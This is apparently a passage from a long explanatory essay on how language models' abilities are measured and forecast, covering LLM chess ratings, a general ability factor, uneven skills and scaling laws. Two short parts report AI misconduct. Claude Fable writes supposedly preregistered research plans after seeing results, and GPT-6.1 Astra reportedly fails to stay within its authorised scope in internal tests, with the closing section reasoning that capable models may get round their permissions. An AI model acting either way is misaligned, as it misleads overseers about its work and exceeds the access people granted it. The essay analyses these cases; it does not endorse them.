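ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and this comparison comes close to measuring that. However, it leaves out everything Astra had learned in training, which may have included practice on similar games.

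### How well language models play chess

A program plays chess against a language model by sending it the position as text and reading a move from its reply. The model has no tree search and no chess evaluation function, though many models write pages of reasoning before answering.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, opened Game Arena, where language models play each other. The models received only text and could not use other software. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition, with an estimated human rating of 1686, and that the runner-up, Grok 4, was rated 1395. By comparison, the leading championship for chess engines admits only programs rated about 3000 or more. In February 2026 *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro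 and Gemini 3 Flash led at both chess and Werewolf, a party game of deception and persuasion. This is some evidence that ability at one game goes with ability at another.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had 13 models play more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players and is about as strong as an average one. Some lost to a program that picks legal moves at random, mostly because they broke the rules or gave answers in the wrong format. The researchers gave most models a list of the legal moves, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating from 1616 to 1819.

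More recent figures come from ChessBenchLLM, a hobby website that also covers models released since September 2026. These are selected results from mid-November, with each model at the setting where it did best:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
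| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 1740 | 1471–2008 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
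| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1164 | 615–1714 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 | 414–631 | 47 |
| Random mover | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

These numbers are not comparable with ratings from other lists. The model o3 has 1686 points on Kaggle's scale, 1948 in ChessArena and 1334 here, although the model itself did not change. ChessBenchLLM ties its scale to engines with known ratings on the chess server Lichess, while Liu and colleagues started every player at 1500 and adjusted the ratings according to results. As a result, the random mover has 400 points on one list and 1524 on the other.

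Differences within a list can be more reliable. Maia-1100 leads o3 by 272 points in ChessArena and by 294 on ChessBenchLLM, so its expected score against o3 is about 0.83 or 0.84. But even these differences depend on the prompt and the opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol is 591 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ChessBenchLLM, but only 130 behind in tests by researchers at Princeton University. ChessBenchLLM also has few games for most models, and its author expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding systematic weaknesses, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

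With those cautions, the list shows that the best language models have overtaken the average amateur since 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 615 points above Maia-1100, which implies an expected score of 0.97 per game. Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, plays chess at about the level of a decent club player. The site's rough conversion puts it at 1763 on the human tournament scale, more than a thousand points below the best humans.

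The models also rank differently at chess than elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index that combines many benchmarks. At chess, Fable is 376 points behind Carbon, with an uncertainty of about 157 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.5 is an even clearer case. It is barely better than the random mover and more than 600 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is three years old and far weaker at almost everything else, would beat it easily.

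### Skills that come apart within chess

The language model C1-4B solves chess puzzles well but plays full games badly, whereas a person who is good at one is usually good at the other. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, the 2026 paper that introduced C1-4B, reports that it solved 48.1 per cent of a set of puzzles, more than most commercial models and more than the Gemini model used to train it. When other researchers had it play 32 full games, it lost them all. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a network with 25 million adjustable numbers, less than a hundredth of C1-4B's size, using only positions and their best moves. It did better than C1-4B on a set of puzzles with 20 themes. A high puzzle score can therefore come from a small system that has learned only to name the best move.

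Puzzles are an imperfect guide to people's strength as well. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gave five players 20 new puzzles each. Players rated 2035 and 2400 both got 75 per cent right, while one rated 2265 got only half. With so few puzzles, luck could account for much of this. But a strong human player who does badly at puzzles still knows where the pieces are, whereas models often lose track of them.

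ChessBench (2026), a separate test from ChessBenchLLM, measures how well a model keeps track of the board. Anyone who has learned the rules scores about 1. In July 2026 GPT-5.4 came first with 0.915 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players on ChessBenchLLM, scored 0.810, below GPT-5.5 at 0.890. The two sites test models in different ways, but among people, a far better player would not normally be worse at keeping track of the board.

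On ChessBenchLLM, which shows the model the board before every move, 98.2 per cent of Claude Fable 5.2's first attempts at a move were legal. At this rate, it has only a 48 per cent chance of getting through a 40-move game without trying an illegal move.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a different weakness by rotating chess positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Only pawns have a fixed direction, so the rotated position is worth the same as the original. In some pairs one side could still castle, but the researchers used an engine to check that this made little difference. They asked six models from late 2025 to evaluate both versions of 500 positions. Even the most consistent model gave values within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 per cent of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. Newer models may do better. Chess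 engines also sometimes evaluate equivalent positions differently when they search only a few moves ahead, though much less often when they search further.

### A language model that plays like a grandmaster

Princeton researchers Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen presented Queen, a small language model with a chess rating of 2697, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). On the same scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and the median grandmaster 2730. Queen does not use a search program to plan ahead, and it explains its moves in English. Anyone who saw only its games and explanations might think it was very clever in general.

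The researchers built it in four stages:

1. They took a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board, and added layers through which an ordinary small language model could look at what the network had computed.
2. They trained these layers with a quiz. The questions began with where the pieces stand and ended with which moves would be possible several moves later.
3. The language model learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this point its rating was 1782.
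4. In each of seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after its best candidate moves. Another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. Queen trained on the explanations that passed a check by the engine Stockfish, and its rating rose to 2697.

Queen's Elo rating fell from 1782 to 514 when Bhaskar and colleagues removed the engine's network from the version that had completed only the third stage. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a fall from 2697 to 514, but the 2697 comes from a different stage. Bhaskar and colleagues report 514 for any player that loses all 32 test games, so the real strength could be lower. A version that kept the engine's network but skipped the quiz also got 514. Queen therefore needed both the engine's knowledge of chess and a way for the language model to read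 it.

Novaknown makes better points about the measurement. The network scores 2987 by itself, so putting its judgement into words lowered the rating by about 290 points. There were only 32 games, all of Queen's opponents were engines, and the researchers set the rating scale using the known strength of networks from the same family as the one inside Queen.

Queen plays chess 600 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations are weaker. Sol, which the researchers used as a judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for how well they used chess ideas such as forks and pins, and gave its own 3.61. Sol may be biased because it is also a competitor, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board. Queen's high score at chess came from a part that does only chess, so it is no reason to expect Queen to be good at mathematics or law. The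 same could be true of any general-purpose model whose developers have trained it specially for a task, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have.

### The common factor

One model's results can always be an exception, so researchers have also looked at many models and many tests together. They ask how much of the variation in scores a single underlying ability could explain. In the simplest version, they put all tests on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write

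score of model i on test j = λ(j) × g(i) + e(i, j)

Here g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is anything specific to that model on that test. A computer finds the values that best fit the table of scores. The square of λ is the share of the variation in a test's scores that general ability explains, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs.

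If general ability explains 80 per cent of the variation in scores on each of two tests, the scores correlate at 0.8. A model that is two standard deviations above average on one test should then be about 1.6 above average on the other, with a typical error of 0.6.

Studies have found a factor about as strong as this. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a closely related method to dozens of public language models' scores on common benchmarks. One dimension explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three explained about 97 per cent. In the same year David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. By comparison, chess skill in people has a correlation of 0.24 with mental abilities. Among language models in general, then, one score predicts another much better than a person's chess rating predicts their mental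 abilities.

Epoch AI uses this regularity to rank models that have not all taken the same tests. Its Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and fits them with a curve like the one behind Elo ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

The index is built on the assumption that one number can summarise a model, so it is not evidence for that assumption. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second dimension and found one, which he named "Claudiness". Relative to their general level, Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better at long tasks with software tools and worse at vision and mathematics.

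A similar contrast appeared a year later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on one made from software engineering benchmarks. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares the two on nine tests, with Astra leading on five and Fable on four.

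### Why the factor is weaker than it looks

A factor that explains 80 per cent of the variation can still be of little use for comparing the best models, because the samples run from very weak models to very strong ones. Suppose that across such a sample, general ability contributes four units of variance to each test and the peculiarities of each test contribute one. The correlation between two tests is then 4/5, or 0.8. Among the leading models alone, general ability might be only a third as widely spread, which would cut its variance to a ninth, or 0.44 units, and the correlation to 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31. General ability distinguishes a model of 2023 from one of 2026 very well, but it is much less useful for predicting which of this year's leading models will be better at a particular task.

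It is also unclear what the factor measures. Training a model with more data and computing power usually improves many abilities at once, and to that extent the factor reflects something general. But developers also publish results on the same benchmarks, and they give their models a great deal of practice in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Scores on those benchmarks would then rise together even if practice in one subject did nothing for another. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor showed intelligence or only achievement.

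We can distinguish the two explanations by testing models on a task that developers have not been aiming at. If the factor reflects a general ability, it should predict those scores too. Chess has probably been close to such a task for most companies, and the results are erratic. GPT-5.5 scored near the random mover, and Fable 5.1 lost all four of its rated games. Gemini models hold the top places on ChessBenchLLM, and Google helped to set up a public chess contest for language models. This is what we would expect if a company's interest in a task mattered as much as the general level of its models, though it doesn't prove that Google trained Gemini to play chess.

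### Hard problems solved and easy ones failed

A person who can solve a difficult puzzle can usually solve an easy one of the same kind, so an examiner need not test both. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how this inference can fail for a language model.

Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, a 4×4 grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides the tiles into order. He encoded a million random puzzles and their solutions as strings of symbols and trained a small language model to continue such strings. The model solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new puzzles. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a puzzle that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its first wrong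 moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

This happened because the million training examples contained almost no easy puzzles. Only about one random arrangement in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. KataGo had a similar problem with rings of stones, which seldom occur in self-play.

Large commercial models are trained on far more varied data than Bhatia used, including many easy problems, so his experiment does not show that they must fail in this way. But it does show that "difficult" and "easy" can mean something different for a model than for a person. For a model, difficulty depends on how much a case resembles the training examples, and we can infer little about that from a list of the hard problems it has solved.

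### Do the gaps last?

One way to read this evidence is through Melanie Mitchell's 2021 warning that people mistake success in a narrow field for progress towards general intelligence. A high average score cannot establish general superiority, because it can hide many failures. Models still have weaknesses that no expert would have, and often nobody knows about them until someone like Hu or Bhatia thinks of the right test. While that remains true, a record score in mathematics is not enough to show that a model can do everything else.

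The opposite reading is that weaknesses disappear too quickly to matter much. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score rose from about 5 per cent to 98 in fourteen months. In 2025 no model in ChessArena could beat an average amateur, but by the end of 2026 several probably could. A claim in March 2026 that models could not learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong by September. ARC Prize, which designs tests to expose such weaknesses, expected that even models able to solve its games would still need many more actions than people, but Astra needed fewer.

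These examples are strong evidence that a known weakness is a poor guide to what next year's models will be unable to do. They are less good evidence about weaknesses in general, because benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. When a weakness gets public attention, a company has a reason to train its models on that task. Chollet would say that the company has bought the skill. The gap then closes quickly, but this is no evidence about gaps that nobody has publicised.

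On the other hand, one improvement can close many gaps at once. Better memory raised Astra's score across all of ARC-AGI-3 and would presumably help with any long task. To find out which kind of improvement dominates, researchers could choose a wide range of tasks, keep them secret from developers and test each new model on all of them. If the weakest scores rose along with the strongest, the second reading would hold beyond the famous examples.

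The two readings are compatible, since one is about what today's score proves and the other is about how long a current weakness will last. A model can be very uneven today and have few of the same weaknesses in a year. It may then have new ones, and the real disagreement is over whether those will be fewer and less serious.

### Almost general?

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, addressed the dispute in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. He counts an AI as generally intelligent if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. By that definition, he calls Fable "almost" there, or "Jagged AGI".

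He tested it on work from several fields:

- **Electronics.** Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games, and everything worked at the first try.
- **Business.** Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take him 20 minutes a month. Fable proposed a service to tell salespeople which parks and waterworks local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 of them for the first issues. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, and suspected that it would need a few hours of human help a week.
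- **Literature.** Fable built a website that recreates a famously hard course by the poet W. H. Auden. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish.
- **Research.** Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when the US state of Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. It had also not registered its plans publicly in advance, as he had asked, and had written some of them after seeing earlier results.

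The remaining gaps are subtler than a chess model's illegal move. Mollick writes that they are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Fable could correct the dull website within minutes of his complaint, but it had not identified the dullness itself. This matters when inferring ability from scores, because most benchmarks measure whether a model reaches a stated goal, and few measure whether it can identify its own poor work without being told.

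His verdict is one expert's opinion of a handful of projects that he chose himself, and no human had fully checked the research paper. ARC Prize reached a similar judgement about Astra in a different way. It called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of the real world does not. Mollick's standard also leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people, and it requires matching most experts at most tasks, whereas general superiority would mean beating the best experts at nearly all tasks.

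## How much can developers predict about their next model?

Deep Blue's builders estimated its strength in advance from how many rating points earlier chess programs had gained by searching deeper. Developers of systems that learn make similar estimates from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They train a series of small models, measure how the results change as compute grows, and extend the curve to the large model they are planning. How well this works depends mostly on which result they want to predict.

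### Playing strength in board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tried the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and rated them relative to a program that plays perfectly at these sizes.

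The results followed the same pattern on every board. Networks with very little training played no better than chance. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks played perfectly. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute should score about 0.70 per game.

Jones could also use curves fitted on small boards to make good forecasts for larger ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Playing strength rose smoothly, though Jones had not known beforehand whether it would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea.

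In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found equally smooth curves for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, playing strength grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. They could not say for certain why the gain in Hex was more than twice as large, so a developer has to measure the slope again for each new game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a developer who knows the slope can work out before training how much compute a desired strength will take.

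These conditions favour forecasting because the rules stayed fixed, every network trained the same way, and a single number measured success. Neumann and Gros compared their results with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and found that DeepMind's networks were much smaller than the optimal size their curve predicts for the compute used. DeepMind may have missed a chance to get stronger programs with the same compute, or Go and chess may follow a different curve.

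### The scaling law for language models

A language model has no Elo rating during training, so developers measure its loss. For each word in a test passage, they take the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and calculate minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all the words, and a lower loss means better predictions. Over a wide range of compute, it roughly follows the formula

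L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds, partly because most sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. The numbers a and b describe how large the removable error is and how quickly it shrinks. Here is an invented example, with E = 1.7, a = 1 and b = 0.15:

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Removable error | Loss |
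|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable error. A developer who had made only the first three runs could predict the other two. The loss fell by 0.292 with the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.207 with the second, which is 0.708 times as much. If every further fall is 0.708 times the one before, the next is 0.146, and all the remaining falls add up to 0.50. Subtracting this from the third run's loss of 2.20 gives E.

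The forecast is sensitive to small errors, though. If the developer repeats the calculation with the rounded losses in the table, E is 1.65 and the forecast for the largest run is 1.80 instead of 1.83. Rounding changed each measurement by at most 0.002, but it changed the forecast by more than ten times as much. Real measurements vary by more than 0.002, so developers do more than three runs.

Small models can also be misleading because they are hard to train well. A developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million adjustable numbers and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but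 imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. For the smallest models, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent for models over thirty times as large.

A scaling law also depends on the developer training the large model in the same way as the small ones. Developers can use it to predict how a bigger version of the present design would perform. If the next model uses different data or a new method, the developer needs new small runs, which it cannot do for an idea that nobody has had yet.

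### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any of the run's early results, and it was very accurate.

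OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For each problem, it estimated a model's pass rate, the share of attempts that produce a working program. The average negative logarithm of these rates fell smoothly as compute increased. OpenAI extended this curve from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

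OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its predictions and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI recorded the predictions in advance, which makes them more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. But it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

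Other abilities were harder to foresee. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man has a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $50, and he happens to win. The bet was still bad, because it loses $85 on average. The test first shows the model several examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models may do worse on such tests when a tempting wrong answer is also the more probable continuation of the text. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have given the wrong prediction.

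The headline result in OpenAI's report was GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the top 10 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI reported no forecast for that exam. It wrote that it planned to record predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same.

Later work suggests that developers cannot always predict pass rates across a thousandfold gap in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar law to Pythia, a family of public models, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Their forecasts for the largest model were reliable only when based on models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. OpenAI may have done better because it had built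 its training system to give predictable results, or because it left out problems that small models almost never solved.

The Pythia results also show that E may have little to do with the task itself. When a model had one attempt at each problem, the fitted value of E was about 2. Under this law, that limits such models to a pass rate of about 14 per cent (e⁻²), however much compute is used. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K in 2023, although OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training. The apparent limit therefore came from the Pythia models or from the fit, rather than from school mathematics.

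### Why a low loss does not guarantee an ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of words, and most of them have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one word in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has gone from usually failing at arithmetic to usually succeeding, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.002 (a thousandth of the natural logarithm of 9). A small improvement in the model's grammar could lower the loss by as much.

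Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, especially if they learned from different text. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and data sources, but with different proportions of web pages, program code, mathematics and other material. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of reasoning and common sense. Neumann and Gros had similarly found that, in board games, a network's loss on positions with known answers was a poor guide to how well it played.

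A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the training data the same. Lourie and Cho's 2026 study cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. The developer still has to find out what abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring objection

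On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, while models above a certain size do well. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict them. If every small model scores zero, their results show no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of a correct answer is that probability to the tenth power:

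| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A developer who recorded only final answers would see almost no progress as the accuracy of each step rose from 0.50 to 0.70, then a jump from 35 to 90 per cent correct as it rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Recording the steps would show steady improvement and let the developer calculate roughly when the final answers would start to be right.

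The objection is good for forecasting because it gives developers something better to measure, but the leap is still real for people who use the model. A tax calculation with one wrong step out of ten gives the wrong tax, so a model can go from useless to useful over a small range of compute. The forecaster also has to know in advance which steps matter, and one mistake often makes the next more likely, so multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only a rough estimate.

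Better scoring does not remove every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that some of these abilities improve smoothly under a different measure, while others remain "stubbornly emergent", a phrase they quote from another paper. Even in Hex, where strength rose smoothly, the smallest networks played no better than random, so a developer with only those networks could not have predicted the improvement.

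### How often task scores are predictable

Lourie and colleagues examined how common such difficulties are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study whose title claimed that language models scale reliably. For each task, they checked whether a simple formula that could be extended to larger models closely fitted the relationship between the score and the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

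Some of this irregularity came from the experiments. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models were too similar in loss. The first study covered a wider range and found a clearer trend. The figure of 39 per cent therefore describes one set of tests under one set of conditions, not the share of all abilities that developers can predict. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the problems.

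The researchers also found that the choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. In one test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured the loss on web pages, but more slowly when they measured it on program code. A developer who relied on the wrong measurement could choose the worse data for an expensive training run.

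### New methods in 2026

Several groups have tried to predict task scores by collecting more information from the small models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to continue the score curves instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 144 training runs with scores on 66 tasks. It predicts the scores for the rest of a run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 words of text.

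The network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. These errors look small partly because many of the scores change little. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, always guessing the average score would be off by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The network also needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it could help a developer decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start it.

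In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) predicted models' performance from measurements on experts' worked solutions. A weak model may fail to solve a problem but still rate the right next step as likely when given an expert's solution up to that point. The researchers recorded, for example, how often the expert's next word was among the model's top choices, and gave more weight to the more informative words. They then predicted how 18 models would rank on tests they had not used to choose the measurements. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they predicted scores at up to 18 times the compute with about half the error of other methods.

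From a ranking, a developer can learn which of several models will do best, but not whether the best one will solve 10 or 60 per cent of the problems. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the score. They made hard tests easier by adding hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a version with some words hidden. They then looked at how scores changed with compute and the amount of help.

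An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a test has 500 problems. Without hints, a small model solves one of them and a model with ten times the compute solves three, a difference that could easily be luck. With 60 per cent of each solution in view, they solve 15 and 60, which is a clear difference. A simplified version of the formula in the paper is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = p × log₁₀(C) + q × H + r

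where H is the amount of help, and p, q and r are fitted numbers. The two hinted scores correspond to values of x of about −3.5 and −2, so p is 1.5. By varying the hints, the researchers can estimate q. If the help was worth 3 units, the larger model's x without hints is −5. Another thousandfold increase in compute adds three times 1.5, which brings x to −0.5 and the predicted score to 38 per cent.

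The full formula also allows for a lowest and a highest possible score. Across several model families and three tests, it cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most detailed case, van Adrichem and colleagues used models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute to predict its GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points. The hints for that forecast came from a stronger model, which had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

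This is probably the most encouraging of the new results, because the method works where small models score almost nothing. But the large models already existed when the researchers made their forecasts, so the test was easier than recording a prediction in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. For the only model family built for studying scale, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used one training run at each level of compute instead of several. The method also requires worked solutions, which may be hard to obtain for problems that no person has solved.

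### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Most of these forecasts are about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 pretraining mattered most for exam results. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers. By 2025 forecasters could no longer safely assume that pretraining mattered most, because a forecast based only on pretraining would have missed the large gain in mathematics that DeepSeek achieved with reinforcement learning.

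The board games show that reinforcement learning can give smooth, predictable gains, since AlphaZero learns only by this method. But they are a limited guide to language models. In self-play, a network always has an opponent of its own strength and gets a result from every game, whereas a language model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

How much a model can learn depends on how often it succeeds at the start. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If its success rate is one in a thousand, it will solve only 1.6 per cent of the problems at least once. If the rate is one in ten, it will solve 81 per cent. Two models that both score poorly on a test may therefore gain very different amounts from the same training. The gain also depends on the training method, as researchers have begun to help models learn from harder problems by giving them the start of a correct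 solution during training.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about what training after pretraining can add. Zhang and colleagues gathered scores for thousands of public models on six tests. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceeded, whatever later training their developers had used. They then checked whether models released in the following months stayed within that limit.

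The limit held up well on four of the six tests, where no more than about 4 per cent of the later models exceeded it. On difficult mathematics it kept rising, so models could achieve more and more with the same pretraining compute. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the limit on a test of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Developers can therefore predict what a model will know better than how well it will eventually reason.

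The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because developers also changed their data and used other kinds of later training. When Zhang and colleagues checked whether the limits held over time, they compared only models within the same range of compute. Their results show that some limits lasted for several months, but not that the limits can be extrapolated to a much larger model.

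### Properties that the curves leave out

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s explanation that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had presumably expected the model to pass such tests, or at least thought it could fix any problems in time, since it had planned a release.

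Neither the loss nor a score in mathematics measures whether a model stays within its permissions. A developer could test small models for this and fit a curve to the results, but these might be misleading. A model that cannot break into a computer will never exceed its permissions that way, so a series of weak models could have a perfect record until the first model that can. Greater ability might also make a model better at both understanding its limits and getting round them, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger. Hindsight Neglect showed that a trend can reverse even on a simple test with known answers.

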